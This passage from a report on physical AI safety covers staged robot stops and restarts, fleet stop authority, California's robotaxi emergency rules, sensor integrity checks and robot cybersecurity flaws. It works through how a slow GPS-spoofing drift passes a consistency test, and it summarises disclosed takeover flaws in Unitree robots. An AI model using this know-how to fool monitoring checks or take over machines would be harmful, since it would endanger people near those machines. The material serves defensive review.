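| Car on a motorway with a failed sensor | On the hard shoulder or off at the next exit | Disable each sensor in turn on a closed track, with other vehicles nearby |

The manufacturer should also repeat each test with another part disabled. A humanoid that can sit down safely on a full battery may collapse halfway when the battery is low. If the planned safe stop fails, the machine needs a simpler backup that relies on fewer parts, such as a parachute for a drone whose motors have stopped.

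The results for each phase have to stay separate. Sixty successful stops in a row would be good evidence for a single phase, but split evenly over six phases they give only ten each, and stops in any one phase could still fail about a quarter of the time.

If the manufacturer cannot show a reliable way to reach a safe state during a phase of operation, the permit should require that people be kept out of the machine's reach during that phase. For a humanoid, the barrier has to be far enough away, or strong enough, to protect people if the robot falls.

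## Who may order a stop, and who may order the restart?

A barrier can protect people from a falling humanoid, but someone has to decide when the robot must sit down and when it may get up again. If a hospital has not settled in advance who decides, a nurse may hesitate to press the stop button because the robot belongs to another department. If she does press it, a busy supervisor may restart the robot before anyone has found out why.

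### Withdrawing permission during a lift

A robot is lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair when the hospital learns that another robot of the same model has dropped someone. The hospital wants this robot to stop lifting patients, but if the robot halts at once, the patient is left hanging in its arms, and if it loses power, the patient may fall.

Eide and Holt use a patient transfer like this one in *ARC-2* to separate two decisions. Withdrawing permission ends the robot's right to carry on working, while a physical stop ends its movement. Their proposal links the two in stages:

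1. The robot loses its full permission and switches to a restricted mode.
2. It slows down and keeps only the freedom it needs to reach a safe point.
3. It continues to that point, for example by returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over, and reports its condition and the reason.
5. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a controlled stop (category 1 or 2).
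6. If it hits something, exceeds a force limit or suddenly leaves its permitted area, it may have to skip the other steps and cut its power at once (category 0).

Step 3 is safe only if the parts the robot needs for it still work. A robot whose certificate has expired can finish lowering the patient, but one with a broken force sensor might crush them. The reason for the withdrawal should therefore determine how far the robot may continue.

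Step 6 can also injure the patient. If the robot is gripping someone too hard, cutting the power could lock the grip or release it completely, depending on the brakes. The hospital needs a robot whose arms hold their load without power, with a lever that lets a nurse lower the patient by hand.

The first five steps rely on the robot's own software. If the AI model that controls the robot is at fault, an instruction to slow down may have no effect, so the emergency stop must not depend on that model.

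Eide and Holt set no time limits for the steps and have not tested the sequence on a robot. They also leave open whether withdrawing permission is a safety function that needs a performance level. If a hospital relies on withdrawing permission to prevent injuries, the radio link and software that carry the order need the same kind of evidence as an emergency stop circuit.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random tests can easily miss a short dangerous moment. If a 40-second lift includes two seconds in which the robot responds badly, ten tests would all miss those seconds about 60% of the time, and it would take 59 tests to have a 95% chance of catching them. A reviewer should also deliberately test some awkward moments, such as when the patient's weight leaves the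 bed.

### From one machine to a whole fleet

| Who | What they may stop | How | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander or patient | The machine in front of them | Button on the machine | Restart it |
| Worker | Any machine in the work area | Button on the machine or wall | Restart it after an injury or near miss |
| Shift supervisor | Every machine on the site | Order from the control desk | Approve a restart after an injury or near miss |
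| Emergency services | A machine in their way, or all machines in a marked area | Telephone, voice link or manual override | Return a machine to service |
| Fleet operator | Every machine with the same fault | Order to the fleet | Lift a regulator's restriction |
| Regulator | Some or all of a company's operations | Legal order to the company | Steer individual machines |

Someone standing in front of a moving car needs a stop that works immediately. A regulator's order, such as the freeway restriction covered in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), does not provide that.

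Giving everyone a stop button invites misuse, but on a slow delivery robot this causes little delay. If passers-by made ten needless stops a day across a fleet of 20 robots, and each restart took three minutes, the whole fleet would lose half an hour a day in total. A robotaxi passenger who could stop the car in a motorway lane might cause a crash, so the passenger's button should make the car pull over at the next safe place.

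Halting a whole fleet can do much more damage. Suppose a company stops 800 robotaxis and has 40 technicians, who each need 20 minutes to reach and move one car. Clearing the streets would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, described a smaller version of this, saying that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights" (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026).

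In most cases, the right order is for the fleet to take no new trips and park somewhere safe. One person on duty should be able to give that order alone. Halting every car where it stands makes sense only when driving on is more dangerous, for example after an update that affects the brakes. An order to halt should normally need a second person's agreement, unless the cars are already hurting people.

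A stop order also needs a time limit, so that a temporary pause doesn't become permanent by default. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes three limits for automated heating, power grids and traffic lights. An engineer on duty could pause a system for up to four hours because of immediate danger. A city official could pause it for 72 hours if, for example, it made crossings less accessible, and a board with community members could impose a 30-day hold for persistent harm. Mushkani tested the idea only in simulations. If a robot has injured someone, it should stay stopped after the four-hour limit until someone more senior decides whether to restart it.

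### California's emergency rules

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to give emergency services several ways to control vehicles that have no human operator aboard. The text of the law on FindLaw includes these requirements:

- A human operator must answer the company's emergency line within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise a vehicle, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it.
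- Each vehicle must have a two-way voice link through which officials can reach an operator within 30 seconds.
- If a vehicle has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it.
- Officials can send an "emergency geofencing message" that marks an area on the map. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

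Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the voice link and override requirements. A company has up to 30 business days to give an agency the details it needs to start sending geofencing messages, so a fire department should ask for those details before its first emergency.

The two-minute limit applies only to sending the company's instruction. The California DMV says that cars inside the area must leave, but a company could meet the limit while a stuck car kept blocking the street.

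Something close to this happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, before the law applied. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the city sent crews to a fire at 5:32 pm. The city asked driverless car companies to avoid the area at 5:32 and again at 5:37, but a Waymo car blocked one of the crews. A dispatcher called Waymo's emergency line at 5:43 to have a car removed, and a dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53.

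Dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Together, the calls would have kept a single line busy only about half the time, so they alone look far too few to overwhelm the service. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the slow answers on a surge in requests from its own cars. A company that wants to meet the 30-second limit in a disaster should therefore reserve some staff for the emergency line, however many cars are waiting for help.

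Three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymo cars stalled around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. They blocked streets and trapped public shuttles, according to a letter from the mayor that KQED quoted. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other major events. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that some of the cars ran out of battery power and had to wait for tow trucks. An operator could not have moved those cars, even by answering within 30 seconds.

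Mariano Elias of the city's fire department told ABC7 that firefighters can report a blockage by scanning a code on the car, but that this only works sometimes. He also described fire engines meeting Waymo cars nose to nose, where the cars detected the siren and stopped when the crew needed them to get out of the way.

The problem extends beyond San Francisco. NHTSA, the federal regulator, reports a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by driving into active emergency scenes, in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. None of these accounts gives the time companies took to answer calls or clear marked areas, so they do not show whether the companies met the new limits. The law's own check is weak because a company certifies its own compliance when it asks the DMV to renew, reinstate or expand a permit. Police can also send a company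 a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington.

A second law, which California enacted on 30 September 2026, should produce better evidence, but it does not apply until July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will have to report their response times every quarter, and the DMV will publish summaries. Companies will also have to send technicians to incidents and warn local authorities about fleet-wide failures. Conklin pointed out in August that existing law did not require companies to provide help at the scene (*Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026).

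The new law also allows penalties of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 40-minute ambulance delay in December would have exceeded that threshold, but a car that held up a fire crew for 25 minutes would not.

A proposed federal bill would require emergency lines and geofencing nationwide. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that the bill does not yet include money to train the public agencies that would use them.

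### Bringing the machine back

Eide and Holt let monitoring systems reduce a robot's permission automatically but require a person to approve any increase, because a mistaken restart can injure someone, while a mistaken stop usually causes only delay.

After an injury, staff should first free and treat anyone who is hurt, keep others away and record where the robot stopped. A technician should then copy the logs before anyone restarts or updates the robot, because either step could overwrite them. Eide and Holt want logs that reveal tampering. For example, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. They calculate that one reading a second for five years produces about 150 million entries. At 100 bytes each, those would need about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, though video would need far more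 space.

The technician also has to find out whether other robots share the fault, which is likely if it lies in the software. Until the cause is known, the site can stop the whole group or supervise it more closely. The case for stopping them all is stronger when the injury is more serious.

The shift supervisor should not approve the restart, because deliveries are piling up and the supervisor's own decisions may have contributed to the accident. At night, this means having a safety manager on call or leaving the robot switched off until morning.

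Under Eide and Holt's proposal, a suspended robot returns in stages. At first, a person confirms every action that could have serious consequences. The robot then works under full supervision for a set period, and an auditor checks the records, the cause and the repair before the robot regains its permission. A robot that lost its permission altogether must also repeat its certification. Eide and Holt argue that operators need a credible way to get a robot reinstated, since those who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems. Similarly, hospital ward staff would hesitate to press the stop button if every press led to a two-day investigation, so harmless stops need a quicker restart process.

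### Drills and incident reports

SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as a company's fleet grows. Companies would rehearse these plans with public agencies by talking through a scenario and, if an agency asks, by practicing on the road. SFMTA has found that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending, which is a good reason to require a successful drill before granting the permit. The drill should add several emergency calls to the test of simultaneous requests described earlier, because a drill on a quiet morning would not have exposed the problem in December.

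City records were incomplete for that evening. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, while Waymo counted 1,593 stops. Many of those stops may have disrupted nobody, but SFMTA also says its staff were too busy keeping services running to record every incident. Automatic logs give a better count of stops, but people's reports are more useful for learning how a stop affected an ambulance or a bus. Waymo claimed confidentiality for the detailed data, so the city could not see where the stops happened or how long each one lasted. A permit could require companies to share this data with local emergency planners.

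### A procedure for a hospital delivery robot

This wheeled robot carries medicines and linen at walking pace. It is safe when it stands still, unless it blocks a door, a lift or a patient's bed. The hospital would post the following page on the robot and in every ward, with a name and telephone number for each role on each shift.

| Step | Who | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | Anyone | Press the red button if the robot touches someone, is about to, or moves strangely. You do not need permission. |
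| 2. Help | Nearest member of staff | If the robot is pressing against someone, pull the brake release and roll it away. Call the emergency team if anyone is hurt. |
| 3. Report | Nearest member of staff | Call the shift supervisor with the robot's number and location. Leave the button pressed in. |
| 4. Clear the way | Porter | Photograph the robot, then roll it clear of doors, lifts and beds. In a fire or medical emergency, move it first. |
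| 5. Protect deliveries | Duty pharmacist | Collect any medicines on board and send urgent ones by porter. |
| 6. Check the risk from other robots | Shift supervisor | If they might have the same fault, withdraw their permission. Send them to the nearest parking bays, or stop them at once if they could hurt someone on the way. |
| 7. Choose the route back | Shift supervisor | If there was no injury, contact or near miss and the cause is plainly harmless, inspect the robot, log the stop and restart it. Otherwise, label it "Do not use" and continue to step 8. |
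| 8. Save the records | Technician | Copy the logs and video before restarting or updating anything. |
| 9. Find the cause | Technician | Identify and repair the fault. Check every robot with the same part or software. |
| 10. Approve the restart | Safety manager on call | Read the findings, inspect the repair and sign. If the cause is unknown, refuse. |
| 11. Watch the return | Porter | Walk beside the robot for its first 20 trips, ready to press the button. |
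| 12. Share the lessons | Safety manager | Within three days, send a report to the wards, the manufacturer and any authority that requires one. Include near misses. |

A robot could complete twenty trips without a fault even if the fault occurs on about one trip in seven, so the safety manager's approval has to depend mainly on what the technician found in step 9. To test the page, the hospital could stop a robot in a lift doorway at three in the morning, hand the page to a porter who has never seen it, and time how long the porter takes to clear the door and reach the safety manager.

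## How can false sensor readings be caught?

A hospital robot may hit someone even when its software and brakes work as designed, because they acted on a false sensor reading. If its scanner wrongly shows an empty corridor, the robot keeps moving, however good its emergency stop is. Sensor integrity is the degree to which people can trust a machine's measurements, and it includes a timely warning when they can't.

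### Why a reading may be false

The simplest cause of false readings is a broken sensor. A wire comes loose, or a knock turns a camera so that every object appears slightly to one side of its true position.

A working sensor can be as wrong as a faulty one when conditions don't suit it. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so it can give a false distance when raindrops or dust reflect the light before it reaches the ground. Low sun can hide a pedestrian from a camera. A technician who tests either sensor indoors the next day will find nothing wrong.

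Someone may also deceive a sensor on purpose. Satellite positioning systems such as GPS are vulnerable because their signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. *Jamming* blocks these signals with radio noise, so the receiver can't calculate its position. *Spoofing* sends fake signals that imitate the real ones, so the receiver calculates a position that looks normal but is wrong.

*Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft* (Romano, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of spoofing events worldwide kept rising through the end of 2025, although the share of flight time affected fell between 2024 and 2025, perhaps because there was less spoofing around Israel. Some spoofers imitate an airport's position, probably to make consumer drones obey a geofence and land.

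Some military tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico involve spoofing. The US Army placed powerful jammers along the range's perimeter to keep the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). A pilot with no satellite position at least knows it is missing, but losing it can also be dangerous. On 14 May 2026, a crewed air ambulance crashed in New Mexico during military jamming, killing four people. The jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), which cites the investigators' preliminary report.

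### How aviation defines integrity

Accuracy describes how close a measurement usually is to the truth. Integrity concerns the occasions when it isn't close, and aviation engineers describe it with three quantities:

- The *error bound* is a distance that the navigation system calculates its true error will almost never exceed.
- The *alert limit* is the largest error that is safe for the operation.
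- The *time to alert* is the longest acceptable delay between a dangerous error and the warning.

Suppose the parcel drone from the SORA example has an alert limit of 5 metres. If its error bound is 3 metres, it can continue. If tall buildings block some satellites and the bound grows to 8 metres, the drone must give a warning, even if its true error is only 1 metre. The dangerous case is a true error of 12 metres with a calculated bound of 3 metres, because the drone flies on without warning. A reviewer should therefore ask how often the true error exceeds the bound, and what evidence supports the answer.

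The longer the time to alert, the more space the drone needs. Its 67-metre contingency volume allowed one second for a reaction. If the warning came two seconds after the error began, the drone would fly another 40 metres at full speed and could end up well inside the ground risk buffer.

### What each check can catch

A *self-test* compares a sensor's reading with a known value. A motionless accelerometer, for example, should measure only gravity. *Plausibility limits* reject readings that are physically impossible. If a drone descends at 3 metres a second, its height cannot fall from 66 metres to zero in one second. *Voting* uses the reading that most of several sensors agree on. A *comparison between different kinds of sensor* might check a satellite position against a camera's view of the ground.

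| Check | Broken sensor | Rain, glare or dust | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Often catches it | Rarely | Rarely |
| Plausibility limits | If the reading is impossible | If the reading is impossible | If the false signal changes too abruptly |
| Voting among identical sensors | Usually, if only one breaks | Rarely, because all are affected | Rarely, because all are affected |
| Comparison between different kinds | Usually | Usually, if the conditions affect only one kind | Usually, unless the false reading drifts slowly |

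Sárosi found that recent research on humanoid safety emphasises collision avoidance based on several kinds of sensor. Gao and colleagues point out that sensors differ in how quickly they deliver readings. When a drone is flying at 20 metres a second, a camera estimate of its position that is 0.2 seconds old is 4 metres behind. Software that compares readings from two sensors to catch a false one therefore has to match their times first.

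### When identical sensors fail together

Suppose a drone has three identical lidars, and each falsely detects the ground on 1 landing in 10,000. If these failures are independent and the software follows the majority, the software is wrong on about 3 landings in 100 million. If heavy rain also causes all three to make this error together on 1 landing in 50,000, that adds 2,000 errors per 100 million landings, which a fourth lidar of the same kind would not prevent.

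Old information can mislead several machines in the same way. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. According to a copy of the investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025), Amazon's ground crew had scanned the surroundings at about 6:58 am and found no obstacles in the way. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49. The scan was probably correct at the time, but both drones flew before the next scan, due around midday. The second drone left the delivery centre about seven minutes after the first collision, so a rule that halted all launches whenever a drone disappeared might have prevented the second collision.

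A backup from a different kind of sensor helps only if the machine can switch to it. On 11 December 2025, an experimental fixed-wing drone flew out of its geofenced test area on Salisbury Plain in England. The operator investigated and attributed this to the drone's navigation module, according to *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The module handled visual navigation and also controlled the switch to alternatives such as GPS, so when it failed, the drone could not switch to a backup. The geofence could not contain the drone either, because a geofence depends on the machine's estimate of its own position.

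The operator confirmed that the drone was not over a populated area, then ended the flight, which destroyed the drone. The operator has since added fall-back logic to the flight control system and a clear alert for the remote pilot when the position data look wrong.

### A consistency test, worked through

A parcel drone slows to 2 metres a second as it nears a customer's garden. Over the next second, its satellite positioning reports 12 metres of travel, but its motion sensors predict 2 metres.

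Some disagreement is normal. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of typical error, is 2 metres for the satellite figure and 1.5 metres for the prediction. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 metres. The test divides the gap by this figure and squares the result:

((12 − 2) / 2.5)² = 4² = 16

When both sources work normally and their errors follow a bell curve, the result stays below 3.84 in 95% of checks. A result of 16 is far above 3.84, so the software rejects the satellite reading.

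The calculation shows only that the two sources disagree. The software rejects the satellite reading because motion sensors are usually more reliable over a single second, but that isn't true of every machine. If a delivery robot's wheels spin on ice, its wheel sensors report travel while the robot stands still, so the satellite position is more reliable.

The test also rejects 5% of good readings. At one check a second, that is 180 an hour, too many for each to trigger an emergency landing. The drone could instead respond only after three rejections in a row, which would happen by chance about once every two hours. This would delay its response to a real fault by two seconds.

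### How a slow drift gets through

An attacker can avoid a sudden 10-metre jump by adding the error gradually. If the false signals add 1 metre of travel each second, satellite positioning reports 3 metres where the motion sensors predict 2. The test result is (1/2.5)² = 0.16, and the reading passes. Allowing for normal errors, the software would reject about 7% of these readings instead of the usual 5%, a difference that is easy to overlook. After five minutes, the position would be wrong by 300 metres.

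A second satellite receiver of the same kind would not reveal false signals, because it would receive them too and give the same reading as the first.

The better remedy is to compare the sources over a longer period. The software can keep a separate estimate of position based only on the motion sensors and compare the total distances. The total gap grows by 1 metre a second, while the motion sensors' random errors partly cancel out. After *t* seconds, the test result is typically about

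*t*² / (2.25*t* + 4)

which passes 3.84 after about 11 seconds, when the position is 11 metres wrong. That is already more than the 7 metres that the parcel drone's flight plan allowed for position and map errors. A drift half as fast would take about 37 seconds to detect and reach more than 18 metres, so going slowly lets the attacker move the drone farther before the test reacts. The real figures would be worse if the motion sensors' errors all pushed in the same direction instead of partly cancelling out.

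Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin have shown that gradual GPS spoofing works outside a simulator. In one demonstration, described in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026), they subtly drew a superyacht a mile off course. In another, they made an $80,000 drone plummet towards the ground.

The effect of a false position on an aircraft also depends on what else it calculates from the satellites. Romano and colleagues simulated an F-16 fighter jet that received false signals tracing circles and polygons. The aircraft crashed only when it also took its heading from the false positions. With an independent heading, it could still be sent to the wrong place. The simulation had no cross-checks between sensors, and most of the crashes were stalls, so the result may not apply to a small drone that can hover. A reviewer can still usefully ask which of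 the machine's other measurements would be wrong if the satellite position were wrong.

### The Amazon crashes of December 2024

Shortly before 10 am on 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. It was returning to its landing pad when its software shut down all six propellers at a height of 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, the same thing happened to a second MK30 at 183 feet (56 metres). Both fell to the ground, and nobody was hurt.

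Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, uses NTSB documents to report that false lidar readings indicated the drones had landed, so the software switched off the motors. A recent software update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain. In its formal finding, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the NTSB cites an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" as the cause and does not mention rain.

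Sources disagree about whether rain played a role. Bloomberg describes the drones flying through light rain, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Both could be right if a light shower missed the weather station. Either way, the two drones had the same kind of sensor and the same faulty update, and they failed within minutes of each other.

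Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two *squat switches*, metal prongs under the drone that the ground pushed in at touchdown. According to a person familiar with the design, the software registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors indicated one. A false lidar reading in mid-air would not have made the software register a landing, because both switches would have been unpressed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30, which normally drops packages from about 13 feet and doesn't land in customers' gardens.

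Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume a different system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models.

An older crash gives Amazon's argument some support. In June 2019, an uncrewed prototype passenger aircraft built by Aurora Flight Sciences fell onto a runway in Virginia. It had squat switches, but the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* explains that its software registered a landing if either the switches closed or it detected a sudden change in acceleration. Strong vibration in flight was enough to satisfy the rule. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, but the landing software did not use it to detect touchdown.

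The rule for combining sensors therefore matters as much as the number of sensors:

| Rule for "landed" | If one sensor falsely reports the ground | If one sensor misses a real landing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three is enough | The motors stop in mid-air | The motors stop normally |
| Two of three must agree | The motors keep running | The motors stop normally |
| All three must agree | The motors keep running | The propellers keep turning on the ground |

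A propeller that keeps turning can injure someone, but a drone that drops from 66 metres is usually much more dangerous. The MK30 weighs 77.9 pounds (35 kilograms) without a package and has no parachute, according to DroneXL (2026). At 66 metres, it has about 23,000 joules of energy, roughly three times as much as the parcel drone in the earlier example.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Amazon's changes on 12 March 2025, including changes to how its MK30 drone senses altitude. Amazon had also found that dust near Phoenix could, in rare cases, cause false altitude readings. Amazon said it now used several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident, but declined to explain how. An FAA document states only that the MK30's camera and avionics system "has redundancy for critical systems". A reviewer needs to know which sensors provide that redundancy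 and whether the same rain, dust or software update could cause false readings in all of them.

### A defined response to doubtful data

A machine needs a planned response to any doubtful reading it detects. The software should require independent sensors to agree before it takes an irreversible action, such as cutting a drone's motors. Slowing down needs much less evidence, because a false alarm causes only a short delay.

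The safety of a drone's response to interference depends heavily on its surroundings, as two drone shows illustrate. In Dortmund in September 2024, jamming or spoofing disrupted a fleet of 70 drones shortly after take-off. The control system switched off their motors, badly damaging several, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Drotek Io Star, Saturday 21 September 2024*. At the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026, radio interference prevented show drones from determining their positions reliably, and 89 fell (DroneXL, 2026). Nobody was hurt in Sydney because the organisers had kept spectators back from the water, but the same response over a crowded street could have killed someone.

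A company should therefore write down how the machine should respond to a suspect reading from each sensor in each phase of operation. If a delivery drone's satellite position is suspect while it is flying over houses, it might slow down, navigate by camera and land at a reserved site. If its height reading is suspect, it should keep its motors running until other sensors confirm touchdown. The machine should also log every reading it rejects, because a rise in rejections can reveal a sensor problem before it causes an accident. A lidar that goes from two rejections a day to 50, for example, may need cleaning or replacement.

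### What a review should demand

*Fault injection* means giving a machine false readings or creating a fault to see how it responds. Most of these tests can start in simulation, but some must use the real machine.

| Fault to inject | What it imitates | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Height drops from 60 metres to zero | A lidar confused by rain | The motors stop |
| Position drifts by 0.5 or 1 metre a second | Spoofing | The drone leaves its permitted volume without an alert |
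| The camera image freezes | A broken camera | The machine keeps moving at full speed |
| All lidars lose range together | Fog or dust | The software treats their agreement as proof |
| The navigation module stops responding | The Salisbury Plain fault | The machine cannot switch to its backup |

Amazon already provokes some failures on purpose. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test of the MK30's emergency landing system in Pendleton. Staff put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30, so such tests should be run away from houses. They should also include thin cables as obstacles, because MK30s hit cables in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 and in Huntington Woods, Michigan, a year later, according to FLYING and to Gil (2026) in *Amazon's Seven-Minute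 Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*. Neither report establishes that a sensor gave a false reading.

The machine also needs testing where it will work. On 1 March 2026, a Norwegian Coast Guard drone flying from a ship in Harstad harbour accelerated, stopped responding to its pilot and crashed into a building. It had completed eight flights there without trouble, but that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. Investigators blamed a combination of environmental effects that earlier testing had not exposed. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on military aviation incident involving a Skyranger drone* (2026) concludes that buyers should test drones in operation before purchase and not rely solely on declarations of conformity.

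*Calibration records* show when someone last compared each sensor with a known reference and how large the error was before any correction. A camera that has turned by 1 degree places a pedestrian 50 metres away almost 0.9 metres to one side, perhaps on the kerb instead of in the road. If a technician finds such an error, every trip since the last good calibration is in doubt. The company should recalibrate after a collision or repair, without waiting for the next scheduled date.

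Finally, the manufacturer should show that *learned perception*, software trained to interpret sensor data, reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Such software often gives each detection a confidence score. If it labels 1,000 stretches of pavement "clear" with 99% confidence, about 990 should be clear. The reviewer should check this separately for each kind of condition. For example, software that is right in all 900 dry scenes but wrong in 10 of 100 wet ones is 99% accurate overall but only 90% accurate in the wet scenes.

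The robot experiments described earlier give only indirect evidence of how well software catches false sensor readings. ThriftyDAgger relies on disagreement between several versions of the control software, but versions trained on similar data can share a blind spot, just as identical lidars can. Sun and colleagues' humanoid monitor became less reliable on a floor with more grip, although warnings matter most when conditions change.

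A reviewer can show the software objects and weather that its makers kept out of the training data, and count the mistakes it makes with high confidence. If it makes none in 300 varied scenes, that would suggest a rate of such mistakes below about 1% in similar conditions. The reviewer should also check that low confidence changes what the machine does. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, but the car did not slow down in response.

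## How are commands, updates and the stop signal protected from attack?

An attacker who takes over the grocery robot's control link could drive it into the road while its cameras, brakes and software all work as designed. A performance level does not cover such an attack, because it measures failures that happen by chance. An attacker can choose the worst moment and repeat the attack on every robot in the fleet. Even so, Sárosi found that humanoid safety researchers have studied cybersecurity less often than physical safety.

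### The ways in

Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, describe drones that emergency services keep in weatherproof rooftop boxes, ready to take off by themselves. Each drone may connect to a mobile network, cloud services and the dispatch system. An attacker might use the drone only because it is the least protected device on the network. Its specialised computers often cannot run the IT department's usual security tools, so staff may overlook the risk.

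A review of the grocery robot could start with this map:

| Way in | What an attacker could do | Control to require | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Send false commands or block real ones | Authenticated commands, and a safe response to a lost link | Resend an old command, which the robot should ignore |
| Cloud service | Reach many robots at once | A check that each account may control that particular robot | Use one customer's account to request another's robot |
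| Operator account | Act as a trusted employee | Personal accounts, a second proof of identity and logs | Ask who sent commands to robot 12 yesterday |
| Software update | Replace the robot's software | Signed updates, and a way back to the last good version | Offer an update with one altered character |
| Maintenance port | Connect directly to a parked robot | A locked port that stays off in service | Connect a laptop without credentials |
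| Supplier | Enter through a part or a remote repair service | A list of parts and outside connections, and separate networks for motor control and everything else | Compare the robot's actual connections with the list |

Each robot also needs its own credentials. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking its password in a year, perhaps because a thief takes it apart. With separate passwords, the company would lose control of about one robot a year on average. If all the robots share one password, there is a 63% chance each year that at least one leaks it, which would expose all 1,000.

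In May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris reported serious flaws, including shared passwords, in the system Yarbo uses to repair its garden robots remotely. Yarbo (2026) accepted his main findings, reset the passwords and temporarily disabled the remote connections. It is now giving each robot its own credentials. Its staff will need the owner's permission to connect, and the company will log who connected, when and why. Owners who keep their robots offline as a precaution have to reconnect them briefly to receive the fix.

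### The Unitree flaws

In September 2025, Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in four models from the Chinese company Unitree, including the G1 humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the robots' software had built-in encryption keys that Makris had already published, and that the robots did not properly check data they received during wireless setup. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby.

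The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. According to Pandaily, it also said that its robots work offline by default and, when connected, send only basic data, such as serial numbers, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that he had found undisclosed transmissions to servers in China, which could include sound and images. An operator can check part of this by recording where its robots send data and how much. In the short term, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off.

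Another flaw emerged in February 2026. *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that outsiders could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's updates, so a robot might trust altered software. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree then offered, although nobody had publicly shown how to install altered software without the owner's knowledge.

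A digital signature prevents this kind of forgery. The maker signs each update with a private key that it never puts in a robot, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. A thief who takes the robot apart finds only the public key, which cannot sign anything. But a signature shows only who issued the update. The faulty update behind Amazon's 2024 drone crashes was genuine, so a signature check would have accepted it. The robot therefore also needs to be able to return to its last good version. The maker must be able to block old versions with known flaws, or an attacker could use this feature to reinstall one.

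Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Olivier Laflamme found another way to take over a Unitree G1 robot after about three months of work. Unitree's cloud service had not checked whether a robot belonged to the account requesting information about it, and the robot's own software contained further errors. Laflamme showed that one G1 could attack another, though he tested only two. This time Unitree cooperated, paid him $5,000 and fixed the cloud service by 6 August, but errors in the robot's own software are slower to fix.

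Finding such flaws may soon take much less than three months of an expert's time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems can now break into hardened test networks cheaply.

### Why a checksum does not prove who sent a message

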